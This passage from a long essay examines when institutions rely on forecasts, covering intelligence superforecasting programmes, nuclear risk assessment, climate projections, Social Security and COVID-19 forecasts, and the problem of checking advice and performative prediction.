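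In 37 cases, a reader moved her forecast in the opposite direction from the one the report implied, and in 32 of those she became more accurate. Presumably the report's account of what was driving events helped her, even though its conclusion was wrong.

### Where the 30% figure comes from

People often say that the superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts had access to secrets. The claim first appeared in *More Chatter Than Needed*, a November 2013 Washington Post column by David Ignatius that relied on an unnamed participant in the project.

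The closest thing to a source for Ignatius's figure is a study led by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, have explained the study's findings and limits. Over 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the prediction market. For example, if the market had a Brier score of 0.20, the project's would have been about 0.13. Fewer than a fifth of these questions had closed when Ignatius's column came out, so he must have got his figure from somewhere else or from very incomplete results.

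Goldstein compared analysts trading in a market with the project's method of pooling forecasts from superforecasters and ordinary volunteers, so this was not a comparison of superforecasters with analysts. The method gave more weight to forecasters with good records and made the combined forecast more extreme. The researchers chose it after seeing how all the methods had performed, although they report that several others came within 2% of it.

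technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, attribute part of the gap to the way the project combined its forecasts. When the volunteers traded in a market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), whose authors run the research consultancy Arb, puts the volunteers' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. With so few questions, a real advantage of 10% could easily fail to reach significance, so this doesn't show that the two groups were equal.

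Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler note that the superforecasters had their own market the following year, and that it did about as well as the method that had beaten the analysts. This suggests that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts in a market too, but it relies on results from different years and different sets of questions.

The 30% figure is therefore about right as a comparison between the project's whole system and the agencies' market, but nobody has shown that superforecasters are 30% better than analysts. The figure also doesn't compare the system with intelligence reports. The analysts in the market may not have been forecasting in their own fields. A commenter on the Arb review points out that a specialist in the Horn of Africa could have been betting on the price of the rouble.

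Secret information sometimes helps. IFP recalls that US intelligence described the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine as "notable" in early December 2021 and later as "very high", while Metaculus users did not put it above 50% until mid-February 2022. But this is a single event, and people remember it because the agencies were right.

### Why did hardly anyone cite the forecasts?

Even on the cautious reading, volunteers with public information had at least matched analysts with clearance, and the agencies' own market had probably matched or beaten their written reports. Yet one person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market. That is about one report for every 10,000 to 20,000 forecasts. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use ACE-style polls in a finished report, although the agencies circulated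 the Good Judgment Project's training course.

Citations may understate the market's influence, because an analyst could look at a price and change her mind without citing the market. One interviewee said the market's output was hard to cite under the rules for documenting sources.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022 to find out what had gone wrong. The interviewees had held posts ranging from regional analyst to National Security Advisor and had spent a median of 12 years in government. The researchers coded each person's answers against five possible barriers, and one person could mention several.

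| Barrier | Interviewees | What they typically said |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is in charge of them |
| Lack of interest | 14 (56%) | Decision-makers cannot act on a bare probability |
| Doubts about accuracy | 12 (48%) | Analysts and officials do not know how good the forecasts are |
| Difficulty of use | 2 (8%) | Busy analysts have no time to try a new platform |
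| Lack of transparency | 2 (8%) | People distrust unfamiliar methods |

The order of the top three means little, since the differences between them could easily be chance in a group of 25. The gap between those three and the other two is much too large to be chance.

These percentages come mainly from answers to a question about how to make new forecasting programmes last beyond the research stage. Such a question invites organisational answers, such as putting an office in charge, and gave anyone who thought the forecasts did not deserve to last less reason to say so. The wording may also have hidden concerns about transparency. When the interviewers asked what information should accompany a forecast in a report, most people wanted an explanation of the method, and others wanted to know who the forecasters were.

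The interviewees all knew about the platforms already, and many had links to forecasting projects. The sample therefore included no analysts who had never heard of the market, though they might have provided the best evidence of why so few people used it. Samotin and colleagues describe their results as informed people's perceptions, which could be wrong.

About half the interviewees thought that people inside the agencies did not know about the forecasters' record of accuracy or did not believe it. One former analyst "truly did not know it was valuable at all" and had assumed that the market was for bored people without a real job. Another interviewee thought that the agencies had tried too early, before Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* made the results widely known. In these cases the record could not create trust because hardly anyone had seen it. One interviewee suggested that a few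 stories of forecasts helping a senior official would win over more analysts than any rigorous study of accuracy.

The record itself was a reason for some people to stay away. One interviewee speculated that mid-level managers feared a system that would document their mistakes. Another described the market as disruptive because it gave a junior analyst's opinion the same weight as a senior analyst's. An intelligence analyst could avoid being scored by writing "we cannot rule out" and staying off the platform. A forecaster at the National Hurricane Center cannot avoid it, because the center publishes its forecast errors every year.

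### Canada scored its own analysts

Canadian government researchers scored the forecasts that the government's intelligence analysts were already making. An early round covered more than 1,500 forecasts from March 2005 to December 2011. The blog post *Forecasting can be useful, but only if done well* (2014), which summarises press coverage of the study, reports that the forecasts were correct roughly three-quarters of the time and well calibrated.

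Stastny and Lehner compare this with their own results using a calibration index, which is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The index was 0.016 for the Canadian forecasts, 0.047 for the US market and 0.097 for the US reports. The square roots give typical gaps of about 13, 22 and 31 percentage points. But Stastny and Lehner used different questions, which they thought were unusually hard.

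Mandel and Irwin reviewed roughly a decade of this work in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) and found high accuracy along with significant underconfidence. An underconfident analyst might say 70% for events that happen 85% of the time. Once an agency knows this, it can shift her forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, much as the Good Judgment Project did, and gain accuracy with almost no extra effort. Mandel and Irwin also found that accuracy fell substantially if readers relied on their own interpretation of words such as "likely".

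Canadian ministers relied on these analysts' judgments before the analysts had a track record, and the scores later showed that they deserved a good deal of trust. Mandel and Irwin add that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, so a track record can't be why governments rely on them. The American volunteers, by contrast, had a record but no established place in the process.

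### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

In 2020 the British government launched its own forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar. By April 2021 it had collected more than 10,000 forecasts from 1,300 people in 41 government departments and several allied countries. Arc Digital reports that about 200 regular users forecast anonymously, using only public information, on the 30 to 40 questions open at any time. Cosmic Bazaar ranks users by accuracy.

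*A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) presents Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States. Its evidence is mostly about participation, and the British government does not publish the platform's results. Cosmic Bazaar had collected 19,000 forecasts by November 2021. The American market had ten times as many, but hardly any reports cited it. High participation shows that civil servants enjoy forecasting or find it useful practice. Showing that they rely on the forecasts would require an example of a decision that a forecast changed.

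### Were the questions too narrow, or was nobody responsible?

Some officials thought the forecasts deserved to be ignored. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues complained that forecasting enthusiasts concentrated on "asking things that can be measured" and made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". FAS's *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo that supports forecasting, accepts much of this criticism. It says IARPA chose questions that were easy to write and resolve, at the expense of relevance to policy, because it wanted to find out how accurate crowds were.

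Another interviewee argued that most important decisions don't depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. This is sometimes true. Suppose a government would lose 10 units of money and influence by closing an embassy, and 100 by leaving it open during a coup. It should close the embassy if the chance of a coup is above 10/100, or 10%, so forecasts of 20% and 40% lead to the same decision. If it would lose 30 units by closing the embassy, the threshold would be 30% and the decision would depend on which forecast was right. Whether a more accurate probability is useful therefore depends on the threshold, which forecasters cannot know unless officials tell them what they are deciding.

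Officials also want explanations, and the prediction market provided a price without reasons. IFP quotes the superforecaster Michael Story on Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser during the COVID-19 pandemic. Cummings had said that some of the most useful material he received described how the disease was spreading, rather than giving forecasts, and that this helped people think through their options. This fits Stastny and Lehner's finding that readers could learn from a report even when its forecasts were wrong.

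But narrow questions can't fully explain why so few reports cited the market. The 99 questions in Stastny and Lehner's study came from reports that intelligence agencies had thought worth writing. In 28 of them, the researchers kept the reports' vague wording. One of these was whether members of one group would "seek to confront" another's militia. The market's average error was 0.30 on the vague questions and 0.31 on the precise ones, and its administrators resolved all 28 vague ones. So the market could handle questions close to the ones analysts were already answering, and an analyst writing about that militia could have quoted its forecast.

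No one expected her to. The National Intelligence Council, which works across the agencies, at first agreed to bring the market's forecasts into analysis, then handed the programme back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their research remit, and funding ended in 2020. One interviewee said that responsibility was spread so widely that no one took it.

Most interviewees who complained of a lack of interest thought that one senior champion with a budget would be enough, even if officials as a whole did not change their minds, because analysts would supply forecasts if an important reader asked for them. Sixty percent also supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents worried that analysts would treat this as a formality.

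The lack of an owner seems to better explain why citations were so close to zero. It also made the narrowness of the questions worse, since an office that served particular officials could have asked them what they were deciding and written questions to match. But the case for an owner rests on the opinions of people who mostly liked forecasting, and nobody has tested it by comparing an agency that has an owner for forecasting with one that doesn't. Even an active owner could not have turned a forecast of whether a coup would happen into advice about how to respond.

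### What had changed by 2026

Ciocca and colleagues list 14 US government forecasting programmes that began between 1994 and 2021. Counting the prediction market, 12 had ended by 2022. Many were fixed-term research projects, so closing was not in itself a failure, but few left behind a system that analysts used. One programme ended before it could build any record. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency announced a market in geopolitical events and cancelled it the next day, amid outrage at the idea of betting on them.

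The longest-running programme on the list is the Political Instability Task Force, which the CIA has sponsored since 1994 and which was still active in 2022. It uses statistical data from many countries to forecast where governments are likely to become unstable. Governments will evidently sometimes support machine forecasts of politics for decades, but the task force's survival doesn't show how often its forecasts influenced a decision.

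The National Intelligence Council returned to crowd forecasting with a project called INFER, which opened a public platform in February 2022. Its first questions were about science and technology, including AI and quantum computing, and its organisers planned two further platforms for government staff. When Ciocca and colleagues asked officials how likely the US government was to adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years, the average answer was 74%. That forecast would be hard to score, because "adopt" could mean opening a website or using its forecasts to make decisions.

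Before a new administration took office in January 2025, FAS urged it to "resume" the study and use of crowd forecasting, which suggests that the earlier effort had lapsed. FAS named the RAND Forecasting Initiative as one of two groups that could lead a new pilot. In May 2026, the research organisation RAND published *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), which explained to analysts how forecasting could fit alongside their existing methods. The need for such a paper suggests that scored forecasts had not become routine, but individual offices may well have been using them.

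AI has spread through intelligence work much faster, mostly for purposes other than forecasting. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes AI systems that translate intercepted calls, search video and summarise public sources for CIA analysts. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" that helps analysts draft reports and test their conclusions. During the 38-day American air campaign against Iran, AI combined targeting data in support of strikes on about 13,000 targets. None of these uses requires AI to produce a probability that someone could later score. The Cipher Brief article mentions "machine-assisted forecasting" as something agencies will need to provide. Some may already be doing so in secret.

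An AI system used for drafting can easily end up forecasting. If it drafts a paragraph that calls a coup "unlikely" and an analyst leaves the word in, the agency has relied on a machine forecast. Unless someone records that the judgment came from the system and what probability "unlikely" meant, the forecast will add nothing to the system's track record. According to The Cipher Brief, analysts are already working out how to cite AI-assisted findings and how much confidence to place in them. What they decide will determine whether the agencies can ever score such forecasts.

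## Do institutions ever trust forecasts that outcomes cannot confirm?

American intelligence agencies made little use of forecasters with a good track record, but nuclear regulators rely on forecasts that operating experience cannot confirm. *Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) reports that when Westinghouse sought approval for its AP1000 reactor, it put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 2.4 million per year of operation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved the design in 2005. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher would take about seven million reactor-years (years of operation added up over all reactors) without a meltdown. By 2012 the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000.

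### How to calculate the risk of an accident that has not happened

Westinghouse's figure came from a *probabilistic risk assessment*, which analysts use to work out what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*). There have been too few meltdowns to estimate their likelihood by counting them, so analysts break a meltdown into smaller failures that happen often enough to count, such as a pump that does not start.

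According to the NRC, analysts list events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and estimate how often each one happens. For each event, they work out every combination of further failures that would damage the reactor's core, and then add up the frequencies of these combinations.

Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once every 20 years on average, which is a frequency of 0.05 a year. It has two emergency diesel generators. Each generator will fail to start if its battery is flat (0.5% of the time), its fuel line is blocked (0.5%) or it is out of service for maintenance (1%). Any one of these is enough, so the analyst adds them and gets 2%. A diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes in this way is called a *fault tree*. The plant loses all power only if both generators fail, so here the analyst multiplies. Finally, suppose there is a 10% chance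 that staff cannot restore power before the core overheats. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000002 a year

or once every 500,000 years. The numbers are invented, but a few years of tests on a few hundred generators would be enough to estimate the 2%. The analyst gets a forecast for half a million years out of records that cover a decade.

The multiplication assumes that the generators fail independently. Suppose that on one occasion in a thousand, a shared cause such as contaminated fuel disables both at once. The chance of losing both rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0014, and the frequency of core damage rises from 2 to 7 in a million. The shared cause now accounts for most of the calculated frequency, although tests on single generators would never reveal it. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and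 caused a tsunami that flooded the generators. Analysts have known about shared causes since the 1970s and include them in their calculations, but they have much less data on them than on individual failures.

### Near-accidents as evidence

The NRC also collects evidence from accidents that almost happened. Under its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, analysts enter the failures from a real event into a risk model of the plant and calculate how likely core damage was at that point. If the plant in the example lost its outside power and one generator failed to start, the chance of core damage would be 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 500. The NRC calls anything above 1 in 10,000 an important precursor.

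In 2024, a typical year, US nuclear plants filed 165 event reports (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Analysts screened out 141, examined the other 24, and identified ten precursors, including one found through an inspection instead of a report. To count as a precursor, most events must raise the chance of core damage by at least one in a million. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years since the programme began.

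Counting near-accidents therefore raises the feedback frequency from almost nothing to about seven outcomes a year. But two of the 74 near-accidents, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so a change in the total from one decade to the next could easily be luck.

The scoring is also somewhat circular, because analysts use a risk model to decide how close an event came to an accident. If the model leaves out some route to a meltdown, an event that went halfway down that route could get a low score. But the failures are real, and a surprising one can show analysts what the model is missing. Siu and colleagues list precursor studies among the activities that have exposed faults in the models.

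### Downer's objection

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, doubts that anyone can know these figures. He and the physicist M.V. Ramana accept that engineers' claims usually deserve trust, because bridges stand up and cars start. They object to claims of extreme reliability for a complicated machine when there is too little operating experience to check them. A calculation for a reactor depends on theories, tests and models of everything from corrosion to earthquakes to staff diligence, and even small doubts about these matter when the calculated chance of failure is one in millions.

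Suppose an engineer calculates a risk of 4.2 in 10 million a year, as for the AP1000, but concedes a 1% chance that she has overlooked something that makes the true risk 1 in 10,000. Her overall estimate should then be

0.99 × 0.00000042 + 0.01 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0000014

which is more than three times her original figure. Most of the risk now comes from the chance that her model is wrong. Downer and Ramana make the same point by imagining experts who are 99.9999999% certain that a reactor will not fail but only 80% certain that this number is correct. The second doubt should already be part of the first number. Littlewood and Strigini's observer of flawless software was in a similar position, since most of her confidence had to come from what she believed before the test.

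They add that ignorance makes reactors less safe as well as harder to assess. An engineer who is unaware of a way a reactor can fail will leave it out of both the calculation and the design. Weather forecasting differs in this respect, since failing to predict rain does not make rain more likely.

A simpler reactor design can have a lower calculated risk while making that calculation less certain. In the AP1000, if normal cooling fails, valves open and water from a tank in the roof pours over the steel vessel around the reactor. As the water evaporates, air flows in through openings in the side of the building and out at the top, carrying heat away. The system needs no outside power and has few moving parts, which lowers the calculated risk. But the industry had decades of experience with pumps and very little with this arrangement. Arnold Gundersen, a former industry executive, argued that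 the openings would make a radioactive leak more likely and more harmful.

In another paper, Downer argues that reliability calculations for new jetliners work in practice, even though they cannot work in principle. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, and earlier models have flown so many hours that engineers have learned about most possible failures from real crashes. Reactors are too few and too varied for engineers to learn about their failures this way.

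### The engineers' reply

Siu and colleagues, who work at the NRC, answered critics who had pointed out after Fukushima that serious accidents were much more common than risk assessments implied. They agree that nobody can validate the assessments against accident statistics. Their confidence comes from data on components, outside reviews, inspections and near-accidents. The NRC found that the failure rates used in assessments were generally consistent with operating experience. It found the same for four of the five types of complete safety system it examined, and had too little data on the fifth.

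They also argue that counting accidents requires the strong assumption that all reactors are alike. One of the counts they discuss has six damaged cores in 15,400 reactor-years, or about 4 per 10,000 reactor-years. Risk assessments for American plants average about 5 per 100,000, an eighth of that rate. But the six include Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor very different from American ones, and three at Fukushima that failed for the same reason. Published estimates range from 1 to 20 per 10,000, depending on which accidents and reactors people include.

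The American record is too short to test the models' estimates of core-damage risk. American reactors had run for about 3,840 reactor-years with one case of core damage, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. If the true risk were 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one such accident in that time would be 17%. If it were about twice as high, as assessments in the 1990s estimated, the chance would be 32%. Neither probability is low enough to refute the models.

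The worldwide record fits much less well, with four accidents in 15,400 reactor-years if Fukushima counts as one. At a risk of 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of four or more would be under 1%. The engineers can reasonably reply that American figures don't apply to Soviet reactors, but they could make a similar reply after any accident, because every plant is unusual in some way. Downer (2013) argues in *Disowning Fukushima* that this is how risk assessment kept its credibility, because official and popular accounts described the disaster in ways that let the experts treat it as irrelevant to their own figures.

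Siu and colleagues go further and say that risk assessments "do not make predictions", so an accident that a model rated very unlikely need not show that the model was wrong. This is true of any probabilistic forecast when only one accident has occurred. But if even a series of accidents could not be evidence against the models, then years without accidents could not be evidence for them.

The reply is more convincing when regulators use the models to compare options. Suppose the plant in the example considers buying a third generator. If failures are independent, the calculated frequency of core damage falls from 2 in a million to 0.04 in a million. If a shared cause can disable all three, it falls from 7 in a million to about 5. The reduction is about 2 in a million in both cases, so an analyst who missed the shared cause would still estimate the reduction correctly, but would understate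 the remaining risk by a factor of more than a hundred. The NRC uses estimates of both total risk and changes in risk, and combines them with inspections and traditional engineering rules.

### What accidents did to the forecasts' reputation

Many scientists criticized WASH-1400, the first full assessment of American reactors, published in 1975. Downer reports that Brookhaven National Laboratory, the government's preferred contractor, had refused to calculate accident probabilities from so little data, calling the practice "charlatanism". A review panel later found that the study had understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary.

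Two months later, a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Misleading instruments led the operators to shut off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks like this one were more important than the large pipe breaks on which earlier safety work had concentrated. The NRC acknowledges in its history that the study had not identified the sequence of errors at Three Mile Island and had examined a different make of reactor. The study had also predicted that the containment building would hold after severe core damage, and the one at Three Mile Island did.

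The use of risk assessment grew after the accident. By 1995, NRC policy was to increase its use in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allowed. Robert Budnitz, a risk analyst quoted in the history, says 40 years on that WASH-1400 missed no important accident sequences. He was judging in hindsight and from inside the field, but the study had made at least one surprising claim about which risks mattered, and an accident soon supported it. A single accident could support the forecast because the forecast described how a reactor would fail, whereas it would have provided almost no evidence for the probability alone.

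### Climate models and their old projections

Climate scientists get one global average temperature a year, but natural swings hide the trend, so a projection may take decades to check. In the meantime, trust rests mainly on physics. The models apply the same laws of motion and heat as physics-based weather models, and researchers can measure separately how much heat carbon dioxide absorbs. Modellers also test whether a model reproduces past climate, but this test is limited because they may have adjusted the model already knowing what that climate was.

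Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, avoided that problem by comparing old projections only with temperatures from after their publication. They examined 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 and called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten projections were consistent, four had projected too much warming, and three had projected too little.

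But a projection can fail because the modeller misunderstood the climate or because she guessed wrongly how much carbon dioxide people would emit. A climate model makes a *conditional forecast*, meaning a forecast of one event on the supposition that another occurs. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also checked the warming per unit of *forcing*, the extra heating that greenhouse gases and other human influences cause, in watts per square metre. They scaled it to the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which is 3.7:

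implied warming = 3.7 × (temperature change / change in forcing)

Suppose a model projected 0.5°C of warming from 1.0 watt of extra forcing, but the world warmed by 0.4°C from 0.8 watts. The projection was 25% too warm. But the implied warming is 1.85°C in both cases, so the model was right about the climate and wrong about emissions. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections passed.

This correction resembles the nuclear engineers' defence that the accidents happened to the wrong reactors, but it is harder to abuse because Hausfather and colleagues applied one formula to every projection, using independent estimates of the actual forcing. The correction could also count against a model. One projection from 1970 was consistent with observed temperatures but failed after the correction. Several others from the 1970s got roughly the right temperature partly because two errors cancelled out.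 They ignored the time the oceans take to warm up, which made them too sensitive, and they left out every influence except carbon dioxide.

The 17 projections are not independent tests, because three are scenarios from a single 1988 model and all are scored on the same planet over overlapping decades. A projection also passes more easily when the uncertainty is large. The results are still substantial evidence for the models, because the early modellers forecast substantial warming before most of it had happened, and a forecast of no change would have done much worse.

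Later checks have been less favorable. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* reports that the generation of models from around 2020 has on average warmed about 25% faster than the real world since 1970, because some of them react much more strongly to carbon dioxide than earlier models did. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, therefore produced its own projections, closer to those of the previous generation, instead of using the plain average. Forecasts of Arctic sea ice have improved. RealClimate's *Model-Obs Comparisons*, a page by climate scientists, says the projected trends went from "much too stable to about right" over several generations of models.

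The decision to discount the "hot" models is disputed. *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official projections say* (Aris, 2026) reports on research that grades the models differently and finds that the hot ones were the accurate ones. If that research is right, existing policies would lead to 3.25°C of warming rather than 2.6°C. Half a century of temperature records has confirmed the models' basic projection that the world would warm, which is what governments mostly rely on, but has not settled which models are best.

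### Does use required by law amount to trust?

Some institutions rely on a forecast because they have no choice. A month after Fukushima, the owner of the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant sued Vermont, which wanted to close the ageing reactor on safety grounds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had recently renewed the reactor's licence for 20 years. Downer and Ramana recount that an appeals court sided with the owner in 2013, holding that only the NRC could rule on reactor safety. Vermont therefore had to act on the NRC's safety assessment, which it plainly did not trust.

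Official budget projections have a similar status. By law, the trustees of Social Security, the American public pension system, report to Congress every year on its finances, and their projections run for 75 years. The same methods are used to estimate the cost of proposed reforms. Some outcomes arrive every year, such as the number of deaths and the balance of the trust funds, but a full projection can't be scored for 75 years. Demography provides some support in the meantime. Everyone who will turn 65 in 2040 is already alive, so forecasters can count them now and need to estimate only how many will die or migrate.

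In *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts*, Kashin, King and Soneji (2015) published what they describe as the first comparison of the agency's forecasts with outcomes. Until 2000, errors were about as likely to be in one direction as the other. After that, the forecasts became increasingly biased, and most errors made the trust funds look healthier than they turned out to be, partly because retirees lived longer than forecast. The agency's uncertainty ranges also became less accurate. Forecasts from successive years share many of the same outcomes, including the recession that began in 2007, so this is weaker evidence of bias than the number of errors suggests, although a recession does not explain the errors about how long people live.

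The agency had enough outcomes to notice the drift. Kashin, King and Soneji recommended that it evaluate all its earlier forecasts in every annual report and publish its methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. A weather service routinely evaluates its past forecasts. The agency was under less pressure to do so because Congress would use its forecasts whether they were good or not.

An institution that is required to use a forecast relies on it, but this isn't evidence that the institution trusts it. A better sign of trust is what people do when they have a choice. The Congressional Budget Office makes its own long-term projections for Social Security, which suggests that Congress wants a second opinion. Official forecasts can also be useful without being trusted. If each party brought its own forecast to a debate about pensions, they would argue about the numbers before they got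 to policy. A shared figure avoids this even if everyone thinks it is slightly wrong.

### Epidemic forecasts, scored every week

COVID-19 forecasters had the frequent feedback that nuclear engineers lack. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups, mostly for the next one to four weeks. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the combined forecasts.

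*Evaluation of Individual and Ensemble Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States* (Cramer et al., 2022) scored 27 models that had forecast deaths consistently. About two-thirds beat a simple baseline, and the combination of all the models was the most consistently accurate. Learning this required checking forecasts against outcomes, which would have taken decades if the outcomes had arrived yearly.

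Forecasts of new COVID-19 cases did worse. If a forecaster gives ranges with 95% confidence, about 19 outcomes in 20 should fall inside them. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) found that fewer than half did while cases were rising in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. Most of the models still beat the baseline on average, but they failed when hospitals and governments most needed a warning. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts because, it said, too many outcomes had fallen outside the stated ranges, but it continued to collect and score the forecasts. It kept publishing forecasts of deaths, which are easier to make because most people who will die in the next few weeks are already infected.

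The CDC's distrust was justified and limited to one kind of forecast. The agency kept another kind from many of the same groups, and it could have changed its mind about the first if the scores had improved. Regulators could not judge the AP1000's calculated risk this way, because the reactor's operating record would look the same for thousands of years even if that risk were wrong by a factor of ten.

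### The domains compared

The table compares the domains discussed so far. The last column is a rough judgement of how much institutions let the forecasts affect their decisions.

| Domain | Feedback frequency | Resolution delay | Outcome verifiability | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily weather | Thousands of readings a day | Hours to ten days | High | High |
| Hurricane tracks | A few hundred forecasts a season | Up to five days | High | High, with specialists adjusting |
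| Stock demand | About a million outcomes a year in five shops | Days | High, except for sales lost to empty shelves | High, with some overrides |
| COVID-19 deaths | Weekly in every state | One to four weeks | Fairly high | Moderate |
| COVID-19 cases | Weekly in every state | One to four weeks | Fairly high | Low after poor scores |
| Geopolitics within a year (crowd forecasts) | Dozens of questions a year | Months | High if carefully worded | Low |
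| Geopolitics over 25 years | A handful of events | Up to 25 years | Mixed | Low |
| Social Security finances | Yearly for the near term | 1 to 75 years | High | High, required by law |
| Global warming | One temperature a year | Decades | High | High for the trend, lower for single models |
| Reactor core damage | Four accidents worldwide from 1966 to 2011 | Decades or more | Fairly high, though counts differ | High among regulators |

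Institutions rely less on crowd forecasts of geopolitics than on forecasts about reactors and the climate, even though the crowd forecasts were checked against far more outcomes and did well. Reliance therefore does not simply follow feedback frequency. The crowd lacked an established place in government, which Canada's intelligence analysts had even before anyone scored their forecasts.

People can also check parts of a reactor or climate forecast without waiting for the whole outcome. Engineers test generators, and physicists measure how gases absorb heat. This works only if they also know how the parts combine, and the shared failure of two generators shows how easily that knowledge can be incomplete. Forecasts of war are much harder to divide up. An analyst can count how often mobilisations have led to fighting, but no one has repeatedly tested the same cabinet to see how often it backs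 down. Two governments in a crisis also react to each other in ways that generators do not.

The legal requirement is easier to copy. A legislature could require ministers to consult a machine forecast before sending troops abroad, just as it requires an annual forecast for pensions. Reliance on the machine might then rise within a year, before any outcome had shown whether its forecasts were reliable.

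## Why is advice harder to check than a forecast?

Suppose an adviser tells the official that a neighbouring state will invade an ally within a year unless the navy blockades the neighbour's ports. The government imposes the blockade, and a year later there has been no war. The adviser takes the credit, but other explanations fit just as well. The neighbour may never have meant to invade, or something else may have stopped it, such as a mediator's offer or a mutiny. The blockade may have made war more likely by angering the neighbour's generals, in which case the ally was lucky. Or it may only have delayed the invasion until the second year.

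The adviser claimed that there would be no war with the blockade and that there would be one without it. The official can score the first claim like any other forecast, but she can't score the second because she will never see what would have happened if the navy had stayed in port. All strategic advice has this problem, since recommending one action over another implies a claim about what each would lead to.

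More cases would not show whether the advice was good. Suppose governments follow advice to impose a blockade in 1,000 crises, and 50 end in war. Officials then know that about 5% of crises with a blockade end in war, but not how many would have done so without one. If none would have, the blockades caused all 50 wars, and if all would have, the blockades prevented 950. A million crises would make the 5% estimate more precise, but the rate without blockades could still be anything from 0% to 100%. With forecasts, enough data does give an answer, although it would take about 960 years to tell apart the forecasters who put the yearly risk of war at 1% and 2%.

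When people can't know what would have happened otherwise, they tend to answer according to their politics. In the early 1990s Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Ronald Reagan had not been president. Tetlock (2015) recalls in *Edge Master Class 2015* that conservatives thought it probably would and liberals thought it probably wouldn't. The answers matched ideology so closely that the question could have been used to test for it. Both sides agreed that Reagan had nearly died in an assassination attempt in 1981, and disagreed only about what would have followed if he had. Tetlock compares such debates to running experiments in which "you always get to invent the data in the control group".

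### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A good warning can hurt an adviser's record by prompting action that prevents the predicted outcome. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of war at 80% in each of ten crises, which is correct if governments do nothing. The governments act on every warning, which cuts the risk to 20%, and two wars break out. The adviser's Brier score is 0.52, where lower is better. A rival who said 20% each time would score 0.16, but governments that believed the rival might have done nothing and suffered eight wars.

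The adviser could protect her record by saying "80% if you do nothing". But then her warnings would count only when governments ignored them, so an adviser whom governments always heeded would have no record.

The official might instead ask for a forecast that already allows for her government's response. Suppose the government will impose a blockade only if the forecast is at least 50%, and a blockade would cut the risk from 80% to 20%. Any forecast of 50% or more will then be too high, and any lower forecast will be too low, so the adviser can't give a correct one. If the government responds gradually, a correct forecast may exist. Say the risk is 0.8 − 0.6p when the forecast is p. At p = 0.5 the risk is also 0.5, so a forecast of 50% is correct once the government has reacted to it.

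Perdomo and colleagues formalised this kind of problem in 2020 as *performative prediction*. They call a forecast like the 50% *performatively stable*. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes this as a fixed point, where predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that result from acting on them. It also recounts how an options-pricing model "made itself true" because traders changed their behaviour to match it.

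A stable forecast is not necessarily a good one. Suppose both armies mobilise in proportion to the forecast, so that a forecast of p produces a risk of exactly p. Every forecast is then calibrated, but a forecast of 50% gets an expected Brier score of 0.25, the worst available, while forecasts of 0% and 100% both get a perfect 0. An adviser who cared only about her score would be equally happy to predict certain peace or to predict certain war and so cause it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a predictor can be calibrated in a demanding sense and still have the worst possible expected loss.

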